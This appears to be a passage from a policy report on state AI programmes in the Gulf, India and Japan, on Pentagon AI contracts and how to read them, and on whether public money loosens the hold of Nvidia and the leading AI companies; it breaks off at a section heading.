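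Abu Dhabi's larger models now come from another state institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In May 2025 it set up an Institute of Foundation Models, with sites in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The first version of the institute's reasoning model, K2 Think, appeared that September and drew much praise as a national achievement. Khaleej Times' *K2 Think* (2025) reported that it rivalled the technology giants' models. But the institute had built this version on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model (Dataconomy, *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5*), and had done part of the work in California.

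The second version, in January 2026, used the institute's own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2. MBZUAI released it with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras (MBZUAI, 2026). The university called it fully sovereign and said that it had used only data that the institute curated. That apparently includes data made elsewhere, because the same announcement, in WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), mentions science questions from Nemotron, a dataset that Nvidia published. There's nothing wrong with using them, but it shows how hard it is to keep foreign material out of a model intended to be national.

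The institute launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, on 3 September 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for watches and glasses. The largest has 375 billion, of which 23 billion are active for each token (WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026)). According to Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026), four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text. If the largest also used that amount, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Falcon 180B's did three years earlier. It should still be a much better model because of better methods and far more training text per active parameter.

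One of the new methods changes attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw information from earlier ones. The model calculates which earlier tokens matter, then collects a "value" from each of them. In K2 Horizon's 36-billion-parameter model, a router chooses among several ways of calculating these values, so the model has more ways to process tokens without using all of them for each one. Xing says it nearly matches a conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data while using a seventh as many active parameters. Such savings are useful to a country with few chips because they reduce the computation needed to both train and run a model.

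About 10 trillion of the institute's training tokens are synthetic, meaning AI models wrote or rewrote the text. Synthetic text makes up for a growing shortage of good human text. But if foreign models wrote much of it, using it weakens the claim to independence, as distilling those models would.

The launch was less open than the publicity suggested. WAM, the state news agency, reported that the institute was releasing the training data and code, but the flagship's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed both as still to come. Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted the missing data the next day. By mid-November, Xing was describing the data, code, logs and intermediate versions as part of the release, so the delay seems to have lasted only weeks.

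The institute claims in its model card that the flagship matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on tests of agent work. The only outside figure is weak evidence, because LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists an intelligence score of 37.8 without naming the index or its version. If the figure comes from the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in the summer, K2 Horizon would be about ten points below South Korea's Motif 3.

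K2 Think V2 has a firmer but lower score, which Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* estimates at 11, compared with a median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size. The company doesn't say which version of its index that score comes from. Version 5.0.1 consists of nine demanding tests, including office automation, programming and physics (Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2*). In November 2026 a small open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines scored 20 on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the two scores are comparable, K2 Think V2, which the Emirates called a milestone in January, was well behind a small model by November.

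### Gulf money needs American permission

The Gulf states can pay for frontier AI more easily than most governments. Their sovereign wealth funds invest oil revenue for the state, and the rulers who control the funds can commit billions without waiting for a parliament to approve the spending. The EU, by contrast, has had to postpone its gigafactories while member states go through their budgets.

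Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched a company called Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model begun by the state's data and AI authority, and put a 34-billion-parameter version into a chatbot that August. The authority had built several earlier versions from the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and trained at least one small version from scratch. Humain presents the 34-billion-parameter version as Saudi-made, but it is less clear whether it was trained from scratch or built from existing weights.

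The funds also buy shares in American AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by G42 and the Mubadala fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Humain said it had put $3 billion into xAI, about six times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Saudi Arabia could have paid for several large training runs of its own with that money, if it had the chips and the people. The investment may turn out very well, but it is a poor route to independence, because a minority shareholder doesn't control the model and can't stop the supplier, or the supplier's government, from cutting off access.

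Chips constrain the Gulf states more than money does. Since October 2023, American suppliers have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to export their most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, because officials worried that the chips, or remote access to them, might reach China. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting conditions. At about the speed of the B200, 35,000 chips would take six months to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Each company's allowance is therefore enough for a frontier training run by the standards of mid-2025, if it uses the chips for nothing else.

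G42 and Humain plan to sell much of their computing capacity to customers. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Emirates is also building a campus with the United States that is planned to reach five gigawatts. That is about five times the power of today's largest AI data centre. When the Commerce Department announced the campus in May 2025, it said that American companies would operate the data centres. The Emirates will host a great deal of hardware, but its scientists will be able to train only on the part that its licences and contracts allow them to use.

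The US government can't easily take back chips once they're delivered, so the Gulf's existing clusters would keep running even if it refused to license more. But a Gulf state that wants to stay near the frontier has to ask for more chips every year, and the US government can attach new conditions each time.

### India subsidises the hour

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The largest part pays for computing. Most of the chips, which numbered more than 38,000 by the autumn of 2025, belong to private cloud companies that the government signed up. The government pays part of the bill when an approved Indian developer rents one. The developer's average price was about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, compared with about two dollars an hour in the estimate for Grok 4.

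In April 2025 the mission chose a Bengaluru startup, Sarvam, to build the first national model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At 40% utilisation, these could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. Despite what the two budgets would suggest, India promised this one company more computing power than EUROPA seems likely to get from the EU.

Sarvam's first release after that, Sarvam-M in May 2025, was a disappointment. It was a tuned version of a 24-billion-parameter model from France's Mistral, and critics asked why a national champion had started from a foreign model. It was a cheap way to learn post-training, but it didn't show that Sarvam could pretrain a model of its own. In February 2026 the company presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They came a little later than the government had hoped,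 since the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said in January 2025 that Indian developers would need ten months at most.

BharatGen is the more public of the two efforts. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay lead it with other universities, so public employees train the models. Its first language model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters. In September 2025 the mission awarded BharatGen 9.9 billion rupees (about $110 million) to work towards a model with a trillion parameters. Its next model, in February 2026, had 17 billion, which is far short of that goal but a useful size for a service in Indian languages.

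India funds Sarvam and provides it with subsidised computing, and it also builds models itself, on a smaller scale, through BharatGen. Sarvam is probably the clearest example outside South Korea of public computing helping a company move from tuning a foreign model to training a large one itself.

### Japan pays companies to learn

Japan's programme, GENIAC, started in February 2024. The economy ministry and its research funding agency, NEDO, pay part of the computing costs of companies and universities that develop models, and bring the teams together to share what they learn. The teams rent chips from cloud companies instead of using government-run computers.

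The programme has never required participants to train models from scratch. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, did so with PLaMo, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens using about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another participant, ABEJA, tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for Japanese and kept "Qwen" in the name. Tuning an existing model is sensible if the aim is a good Japanese assistant at low cost, but Japanese engineers learn more about pretraining by building a model from scratch, which matters if the country ever has to manage without foreign models.

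Grants for many separate teams were unlikely to produce a frontier model, and in December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much bigger plan. The government would provide about a trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years to a new company involving SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others. The company would develop a domestic model with around a trillion parameters, partly for use in robots. The government would still be a funder rather than a builder, but the company's existence would depend on its money. South Korea similarly decided in 2026 that sharing chips among several contestants wouldn't be enough to produce a frontier model.

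The table compares the programmes. It includes scores only where an outside organisation lists them. These scores come from different indexes or versions, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

| Programme | Who pays | Whose chips | Who trains | Main release or plan | State role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public universities and supercomputing centre | Nvidia, in the public Alps machine | Public scientists, from scratch | 70 billion parameters; first version listed at 7.7 | Builder and host |
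| OpenEuroLLM, EU | €37.4 million project budget | Four EuroHPC supercomputers | Consortium of 20, from scratch | Test models of 2 billion parameters; 8 billion planned | Funder and host |
| EUROPA, EU | EU, in computing time | EuroHPC supercomputers | Domyn's consortium | More than 400 billion parameters planned | Host |
| Gigafactories, EU | €30 billion planned, mostly private | Not yet chosen, probably American | Future customers | Up to seven sites; tender delayed | Host, by buying computing time |
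| Sovereign AI Unit, Britain | Up to £500 million, plus computing time | Nvidia, in the public Isambard-AI | Startups | Mostly specialised models | Funder and host |
| AMIAD, France | Defence ministry; sum unclear | French infrastructure | Mistral | Mistral's models for defence use | Buyer and adapter |
| Falcon, UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Nvidia, rented from Amazon for Falcon 180B | State institute, from scratch | 180 billion parameters in 2023, then smaller models | Builder |
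| K2, UAE | Abu Dhabi's state university | Unclear for training | University staff; tuned Qwen in 2025, own base model since | 375 billion parameters; listed at 37.8 | Builder |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | Nvidia, under US licence | State-owned company | ALLaM, 34 billion parameters | Builder, and funder of xAI |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years | Mostly private Indian clouds | Sarvam and BharatGen; Sarvam first tuned a Mistral model | 105 billion parameters (Sarvam), 17 billion (BharatGen) | Funder and host; builder through BharatGen |
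| GENIAC, Japan | Economy ministry and NEDO | Rented from cloud companies | Companies and universities, some from scratch | PLaMo, 100 billion parameters; a trillion planned separately | Funder |

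## How can an outsider find out what a state programme is doing?

Most public information about state AI programmes comes from people with a stake in them, including ministers who want credit and developers who want customers. But governments also create records for other reasons, such as paying a supplier or defending a lawsuit, and those records can be more revealing. The table ranks the main kinds of record by how much an outsider can learn from them about whether a state has really trained a model.

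| Source | What it can establish | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Court findings | How a system works and what the parties agreed | Sealed evidence and anything outside the dispute |
| Auditors' reports | Whether an agency did what it promised | Recent events and classified details |
| Contracts, contract notices and spending databases | Who supplies what, and how much money is committed | Redacted terms and the quality of the result |
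| Satellite and power data | The existence and rough size of a large data centre | Who uses it, and for what |
| Technical reports and model cards | A model's size, origin and training method | Unflattering tests and some sources of data |
| Statutes and executive orders | What officials must do | Whether they did it |
| Budget justifications | What an agency wants to buy | Whether the legislature paid for it |
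| Press releases | Who is taking part in a programme | Failures, delays and committed sums |
| Officials' interviews | What officials want people to think they intend | Whatever they would rather not discuss |

Court records are the best place to start, because each side has a reason to attack the other's evidence and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the public would probably not know that the company can't read what officers type into Claude Gov. A judge's findings of fact deserve more trust than the inferences drawn from them, since the courts in California and Washington inferred different motives from some of the same events.

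Auditors can demand internal records, but they arrive late and check few programmes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for the US Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 civilian agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries in their lists of AI uses.

A technical report is more credible when the developers also publish the model's weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own tests of Atria Dawn, but anyone who doubts the scores can download the model and repeat the tests.

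An executive order shows what a president has ordered, but it is poor evidence of what happened afterwards. Budget justifications, in which agencies explain their spending requests, are weaker evidence still, because Congress may reject the request, as both chambers did for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Intelligence agencies' requests are mostly secret. The US government publishes the total intelligence budget each year but not how much of it goes to AI.

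Interviews rank last as evidence because officials can be vague without consequences. For example, Cameron Stanley's remark about "government-owned environments" led to headlines about a Pentagon-built model. Officials are easier to believe when they admit something awkward, as when Imanol Schlag said that Apertus was not competing with companies' frontier models.

### From $200 million to $2 million

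The same contract can look different in different records, as the Pentagon's awards of July 2025 show. In a press release on 14 July, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a "$200M ceiling", which is the most the contract may pay. The office did not state how much it had committed.

The companies had no reason to understate the number. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) used the word "ceiling" in the text but not in the headline. News reports such as Albon's correctly described the contract as worth "up to $200 million" but didn't include the committed sum either.

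The Pentagon's daily list of contracts shows how much money the government has committed to a company. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), published the day the AI awards were announced, gives each award "a value of $200,000,000" but says the government is obligating $1,999,998. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, so each company was sure of only about 1% of the stated value.

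The list contains only three of the four awards, because OpenAI had received its own a month earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's obligation was also just under $2 million. A search of the list for "xAI" or "Grok" would have found nothing, because the third award went to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting company.

The four ceilings totalled $800 million, and the four initial obligations totalled about $8 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) explained that the $800 million depended on the Pentagon exercising all its options, which it didn't have to do.

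USAspending, the US government's public website for tracking its spending, doesn't have to include "other transaction agreements", according to Jack Poulson, who investigates military technology contracts. The Decoder explains that these flexible contracts fall outside the standard procurement rules. Researchers had found such agreements in the main procurement database, but Poulson writes that the Trump administration began phasing out anonymous access to it.

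Commercial copies of the procurement records still exist. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* reproduces the OpenAI record, which was last modified in March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, but total obligations were still $2.0 million and the agreement's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

The $200 million ceiling appears only in a reprint of the original notice, not in the record's value fields. A researcher who relied on those fields would think OpenAI had a $2 million contract that the Pentagon had already fully funded.

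| Record | Sum for each company | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Up to $200 million | The Pentagon is spending $800 million |
| Contract notice | $200 million "value", $1,999,998 committed | xAI received nothing |
| Procurement record | About $2 million, both committed and potential | The contract can never pay more |

HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, the records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase, show the same obligations, but these copies date from August 2025, so they would not include later payments. The end dates differ between records. The July notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, while Anthropic announced a two-year agreement and its procurement record runs to July 2027.

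At Grok 4's estimated price per operation, $2 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. The initial payments could therefore fund prototypes and engineers' time but not a new frontier model. US Cyber Command committed more money in a less publicised contract, obligating $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for what HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists as "AI platform training".

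### What the spending records miss

The government can use a model widely even when its recorded spending obligations for that model are low. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Hundreds of thousands of people might be using Claude under such a deal, but a spending database would show almost no spending on it. In September 2026, GSA announced a ChatGPT offer that charges by consumption, so spending on it should be a better guide to use.

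Payments can also appear under another company's name. If the Pentagon pays Palantir for software that contains a language model, the public record may name only Palantir. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately respond to a question about the financial terms of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks.

An outsider who can get the contracts will find them far more specific than the press release. The Intercept, a news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the more than 400 pages it obtained on the four awards and their later amendments. The article reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military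 utility, or enhance military decision making" and to forecast the risks of their own future models. These terms support the view that the Pentagon was having existing models adapted.

But the government had redacted much of the text. By September 2026 it had released a contract covering classified networks for only one of the companies, OpenAI.

A released contract can also be misleading. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI.

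OpenAI says that the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, shows that OpenAI agreed to some version with the same number. The clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, which OpenAI doesn't dispute, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, didn't settle the question in an interview, suggesting only that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

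Other records requests have revealed less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000 for a test. When journalists asked for documents about it, they received whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says the military's growing use of AI has been subject to "minimal transparency".

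The type of contract doesn't explain all of this secrecy, because the Energy Department also uses other transaction agreements for the Genesis Mission but publishes templates for them. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* includes alternative terms for patents and for open or proprietary data. A template shows outsiders where the negotiation started, though not what a particular company negotiated.

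### How Epoch AI counts models and machines

Researchers who want to count all the developers, rather than check one programme, usually turn to Epoch AI. Its staff look for models in research papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and decide which ones meet their criteria for being notable. They record who made each model and where, and estimate its training compute if they can.

This method finds only models that someone has mentioned in public. Nobody knows how many others would qualify, so any estimate of how complete the list is would be a guess. A few secret models wouldn't change the proportions much. If governments had secretly trained five notable models in 2025, the total would rise from 95 to 100, and industry's share would fall from 91.6% to 87%. But the count of government builders would be badly wrong, because companies and universities made all but two of the 95 models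 on the list.

The supercomputer dataset by Pilz and colleagues has a larger gap, since they estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The public share was about 15% in the dataset in 2025, but it could be very different worldwide. Assuming 15% coverage, the worldwide public share would be only about 2% if the dataset includes every public machine, but about 28% if public machines make up 30% of the missing capacity.

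The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because companies are more secretive owners than states. The higher one would require states to be hiding about a quarter of the world's capacity. Such omissions do more damage than random gaps, which would make the estimate less precise. If one kind of owner hides its machines more often than another, a bigger dataset compiled the same way would repeat the error.

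Secrecy can also bias the two counts in opposite directions. Outsiders will underestimate governments' importance as builders if an intelligence agency hides a model, and overestimate the importance of public computing if a company hides a cluster.

### What a satellite can see

A data centre building is hard to hide, even if its owner keeps it out of the press. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite images and construction permits, and use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw. This works because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove.

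Power use gives a rough idea of how large a project a state could hide from outsiders. A server with eight B200 chips draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The 2,900 chips needed to match GPT-4's training compute in 90 days would draw about 5 megawatts before cooling. Many ordinary data centres use more than that, so a state could hide such a project in one. The 71,000 chips needed to match Grok 4 would draw about 127 megawatts, around a sixth of San Diego's average use. A site like that needs large power lines and a lot of cooling, so somebody is likely to notice it.

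However, satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. They could help confirm that Argonne had built Solstice, but not whether scientists were using it to train a language model or to simulate a fusion reactor. Images also can't show who is renting a company's data centre, so a government could spread a secret training run across a commercial cloud without constructing a building.

### Apertus and Claude Gov

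Even developers that publish a lot leave much out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Some of the criteria and companies had changed, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much more secretive the industry became. But the index found companies especially reluctant to disclose their training data and computing, which an outsider needs to know about to judge a claim to have built a model.

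The index scores companies, not public laboratories, so it has no figure for Apertus. The AI Accountability Lab's score for Apertus isn't comparable, because it covers only the public summary of the training data. The gap in disclosure between this publicly funded model and a military version of a company's model is nonetheless plain:

| Information | Apertus | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | Closed |
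| Training data and code | Published | Unpublished |
| Size | 70 billion parameters for the larger version | Unpublished |
| Training compute | Easy to calculate from published figures | Unpublished |
| Test scores | Published, and outsiders can repeat the tests | Apparently none |
| Rules for users | Published | Known in part, largely through a lawsuit |
| Users | At least 70 outside deployments, by one project member's count | Defence and intelligence agencies, with few details |

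Military secrecy explains only part of the difference. Anthropic also keeps the weights and training data of its commercial models closed. But it publishes long reports on how those models perform in tests, including tests for dangerous behaviour, and doesn't seem to have published one for Claude Gov. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when working with classified information and understood intelligence documents better, but outsiders can't check either claim. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for withholding some results, since an enemy could learn from a list of a military model's weaknesses.

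Apertus is much less transparent about its users. A ministry could download the model and tune it for surveillance without telling Zurich or Lausanne.

### Judging a headline

A reader who sees that a government is "building its own AI" can check the claim in a few steps:

1. Find the original statement and see what the government says it is building. A data centre, a chatbot portal or a secure network is not a model.
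2. Look for a base model, which the model card usually names. The first version of K2 Think was a celebrated Emirati achievement, but it started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.
3. Find out whose staff did the pretraining. If they work for a company, ask whether it could have trained the model without the state.
4. Use the obligation instead of the ceiling and convert it into computing. At Grok 4's estimated price, a million dollars buys about 10²⁴ FLOP, and matching GPT-4 takes about 20 times as much. If the state also supplies computers, add their output.
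5. Check whether the model exists yet, or is still in training or only planned.
6. Look for a test score from someone other than the developer or its sponsor, and note the date and version of the test.
7. If the answers are missing, treat the claim as unproven. For a secret programme, consider whether a state could hide a project of that size.

A July 2025 newspaper headline saying that the Pentagon was spending $800 million to build its own frontier AI would have failed the first step, because the press release describes "agentic AI workflows" and "commercially available solutions". It would also have failed the fourth, because the Pentagon had committed $8 million, enough to buy about two-fifths of the computing used to train GPT-4, a model that was by then more than two years old.

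## Do state programmes weaken the hold of the leading companies?

State programmes have given buyers a few more models to choose from. But most of these programmes run on Nvidia's chips, so they have probably also strengthened the company that was already hardest to avoid. A company has a hold on its customers if they can't easily switch when it raises prices or changes its terms. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months, but a state would find it much harder to replace Nvidia.

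### Two views of where public money goes

People who think state programmes weaken the leading companies' hold can point to a gap in private funding. Mint, reprinting a Wall Street Journal article, reports that AI startups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it in funding rounds for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, said other investors repeatedly told him they didn't want to back an open-weight company because it would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Others doubted that anyone could earn much from a model that is free to download. If investors have reasons to avoid funding competition, a government can fund a developer that they would neglect, and everyone can use the open weights that result.

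Public bodies may also be able to run some AI services without the largest vendors. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services worked on an organisation's own premises with modest computers and budgets. This is encouraging for bodies such as tax offices, but running such a service is far easier than training a frontier model.

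Sceptics reply that the money ends up with the same few suppliers. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with oil and argue that companies have turned sovereignty into a product, selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments. Purchases that ministers present as a step towards independence can be a growing market for the seller. The paper reproduces a map of sovereign AI projects that Nvidia showed its investors in 2024.

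Investments and purchases can also form a circle. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces one through Abu Dhabi. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which helped to found the investment company MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The sums are too different for this to be the same money throughout, but the companies have a stake in one another's success, which makes the Emirates' investment poorly suited to reducing anyone's dependence on Microsoft or OpenAI.

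### Choice at each layer

Cen and colleagues searched the web for news, press releases and company blogs about 36 large model developers, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Their data cover more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's share. If one company has half of a market and two others have a quarter each, the index is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.375. Dividing one by 0.375 gives 2.7, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.7 equal companies. By this measure, the 740 companies in chips and computing were about as concentrated as 18 equal ones, the 1,204 in models as 28, and the 559 in data as 38. They also found that concentration has tended to rise since 2023 even as more companies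 have entered.

These figures overstate how much choice buyers have because they count reported relationships, not sales. A startup's partnership with a bank counts as much in a given month as a sale of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Cen and colleagues expect revenue shares to show more concentration. Their map is also most complete around the large developers they started from.

The next table gives rough estimates of the choice a state-backed builder has in practice.

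| Layer | Suppliers to choose from | If one refuses to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Two main sellers outside China, Nvidia and AMD | Turn to the other and rewrite some software |
| Data centres | Dozens for 2,000 chips, a handful for 100,000 | Rent elsewhere or use a public machine |
| Pretrained models | About a dozen developers of strong open-weight models, about five of leading closed ones | Keep using weights already downloaded |
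| Adaptation | Probably hundreds of firms, plus the state's own staff | Hire another team |
| Applications | Thousands | Switch, or write another |

A state that chooses AMD over Nvidia still depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips. It can also rent chips that cloud companies design for themselves, but then it depends on the cloud company. China has Huawei and several smaller chipmakers, although its developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

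The choice of data centre depends on the country and the size of the project. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a worldwide census of chips in public clouds that divides countries into three groups. A few have enough computing power to develop AI, others have only enough to run it, and many have a negligible amount. A government in the last group has to send its work abroad or build a data centre first.

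Open weights are the main reason buyers have much more choice among models, and open-weight developers have also put most of the commercial pressure on the American companies. Mint reports that many companies turned to Chinese open-weight models as their AI bills multiplied, and that OpenAI and others have cut some of their prices to compete. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals did more to bring this about than any ministry's own model, though the Chinese state has helped some of them.

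Governments are near the downstream end of the AI supply chain. Cen and colleagues scored organisations by how much they supply to others compared with what they receive. TSMC scored highest, while the four lowest scores among well-connected organisations belonged to the United States, India, US federal agencies and the US military. This fits governments' role as buyers of far more AI than they supply.

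### Nvidia as supplier, investor and competitor

Nvidia sells chips to states, invests in young model developers and publishes its own models. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, 93% of it from data centres. Its revenue from what it calls sovereign AI more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, but the article gives no dollar figure. It is also unclear which customers Nvidia counts as sovereign.

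Most state buyers are too small to bargain with Nvidia. South Korea plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on chips, or about $2.9 billion, which Nvidia takes in every two or three days. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter, so about $75 of every $100 a customer pays remains after the direct costs of making the product. A large part of the public money for "national" AI is therefore gross profit for one American company. Margins this high should attract competitors, and AMD has won the US Energy Department's Lux and Discovery machines. But Nvidia has raised its supply commitments to $390 billion, largely through long-term contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. AI chips need a lot of memory, so a smaller chipmaker may struggle to get enough.

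Nvidia nonetheless has good commercial reasons to help new builders. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, more than half the total, and several of them design chips that could replace Nvidia's. Sales to all other customers grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the largest cloud companies. Every state or startup that trains its own model makes Nvidia less reliant on a few powerful customers. Cheap models also help Nvidia because people use them more, which takes more chips.

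Nvidia gives away the kind of model that OpenAI sells. It released the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with training data and recipes as well as weights, and *Open-Source Speed Demon* (2026) calls it the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Meta's Llama 4. A public laboratory that would need years to produce such material can use Nvidia's, as the Emirati team behind K2 Think did, without having to buy anything in return.

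Nvidia's investments are harder to judge. Mint lists Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines among the open-weight developers that Nvidia has backed. Reflection spends heavily on renting Nvidia chips from other companies, so some of Nvidia's investment probably comes back to it as sales. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers download open weights. Nvidia could run the site as before, but a government that chose open weights to avoid relying on one American company might come to rely on another for the chips, the downloads and sometimes the model itself. China already offers its developers an alternative site, the National Supercomputing Internet.

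Nvidia therefore fits both views of public money, because it is helping to create competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic and earns more from nearly all of them as they grow.

### What Arcee did in 33 days

Arcee AI shows how little money a competent small company needs to train a large model. It has about 30 staff and had raised $50 million in total when it trained Trinity Large. The company complained in *The Trinity Manifesto* that most American work on open models had consisted of "polishing other people's checkpoints", and it set out to pretrain a model itself.

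Arcee AI rented 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and ran them for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. In that time it trained its model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*. Only 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token, so the run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. The whole effort cost about $20 million, including salaries, data and three smaller models.

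The run wasn't especially efficient. If a B300 is about as fast as a B200, the chips did only around 10% of the arithmetic they could have done in 33 days, well below the 40% utilisation usually assumed. The network's design is probably part of the reason. For each token, a router picks four of the network's 256 experts, and time is lost sending tokens to the chips that hold those experts. A router can also start sending tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the rest untrained. VentureBeat reports that Arcee had to develop a new way of correcting the router to prevent this.

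Arcee also depended on Nvidia. VentureBeat reports that the company had early access to Nvidia's B300 chips. Lucas Atkins of Arcee said the training run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation, and he thought the field would have moved on by then.

Many governments could afford to do the same. With the computing time India promised it, Sarvam could in theory do about five times as much arithmetic as Arcee's chips did at their peak. OpenEuroLLM has about twice Arcee's budget, plus free time on supercomputers, but in its first year it trained test models of two billion parameters. The comparison is harsh, because OpenEuroLLM has to share its money among 20 organisations and cover dozens of languages. Still, it suggests that a small team with one goal and one budget can get further than a consortium with more resources.

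Trinity Large is not a frontier model. Mint says that it trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many leading tests, and that Chinese open-weight models still outperform the American ones. Arcee has shown that a new builder can enter cheaply, which is encouraging for states that want their own, but staying near the frontier costs far more.

The US government's contribution was mostly non-financial, since the Energy Department announced no payment for Genesis-Science-1. Less than two months after Arcee agreed to build that model, new investors valued the company at over $1 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. Its previous valuation was $240 million. Arcee's association with the department may well have reassured the investors, but Trinity Large and the growing demand for American open models could also explain the rise.

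### How Reflection AI and Poolside compare with the Chinese

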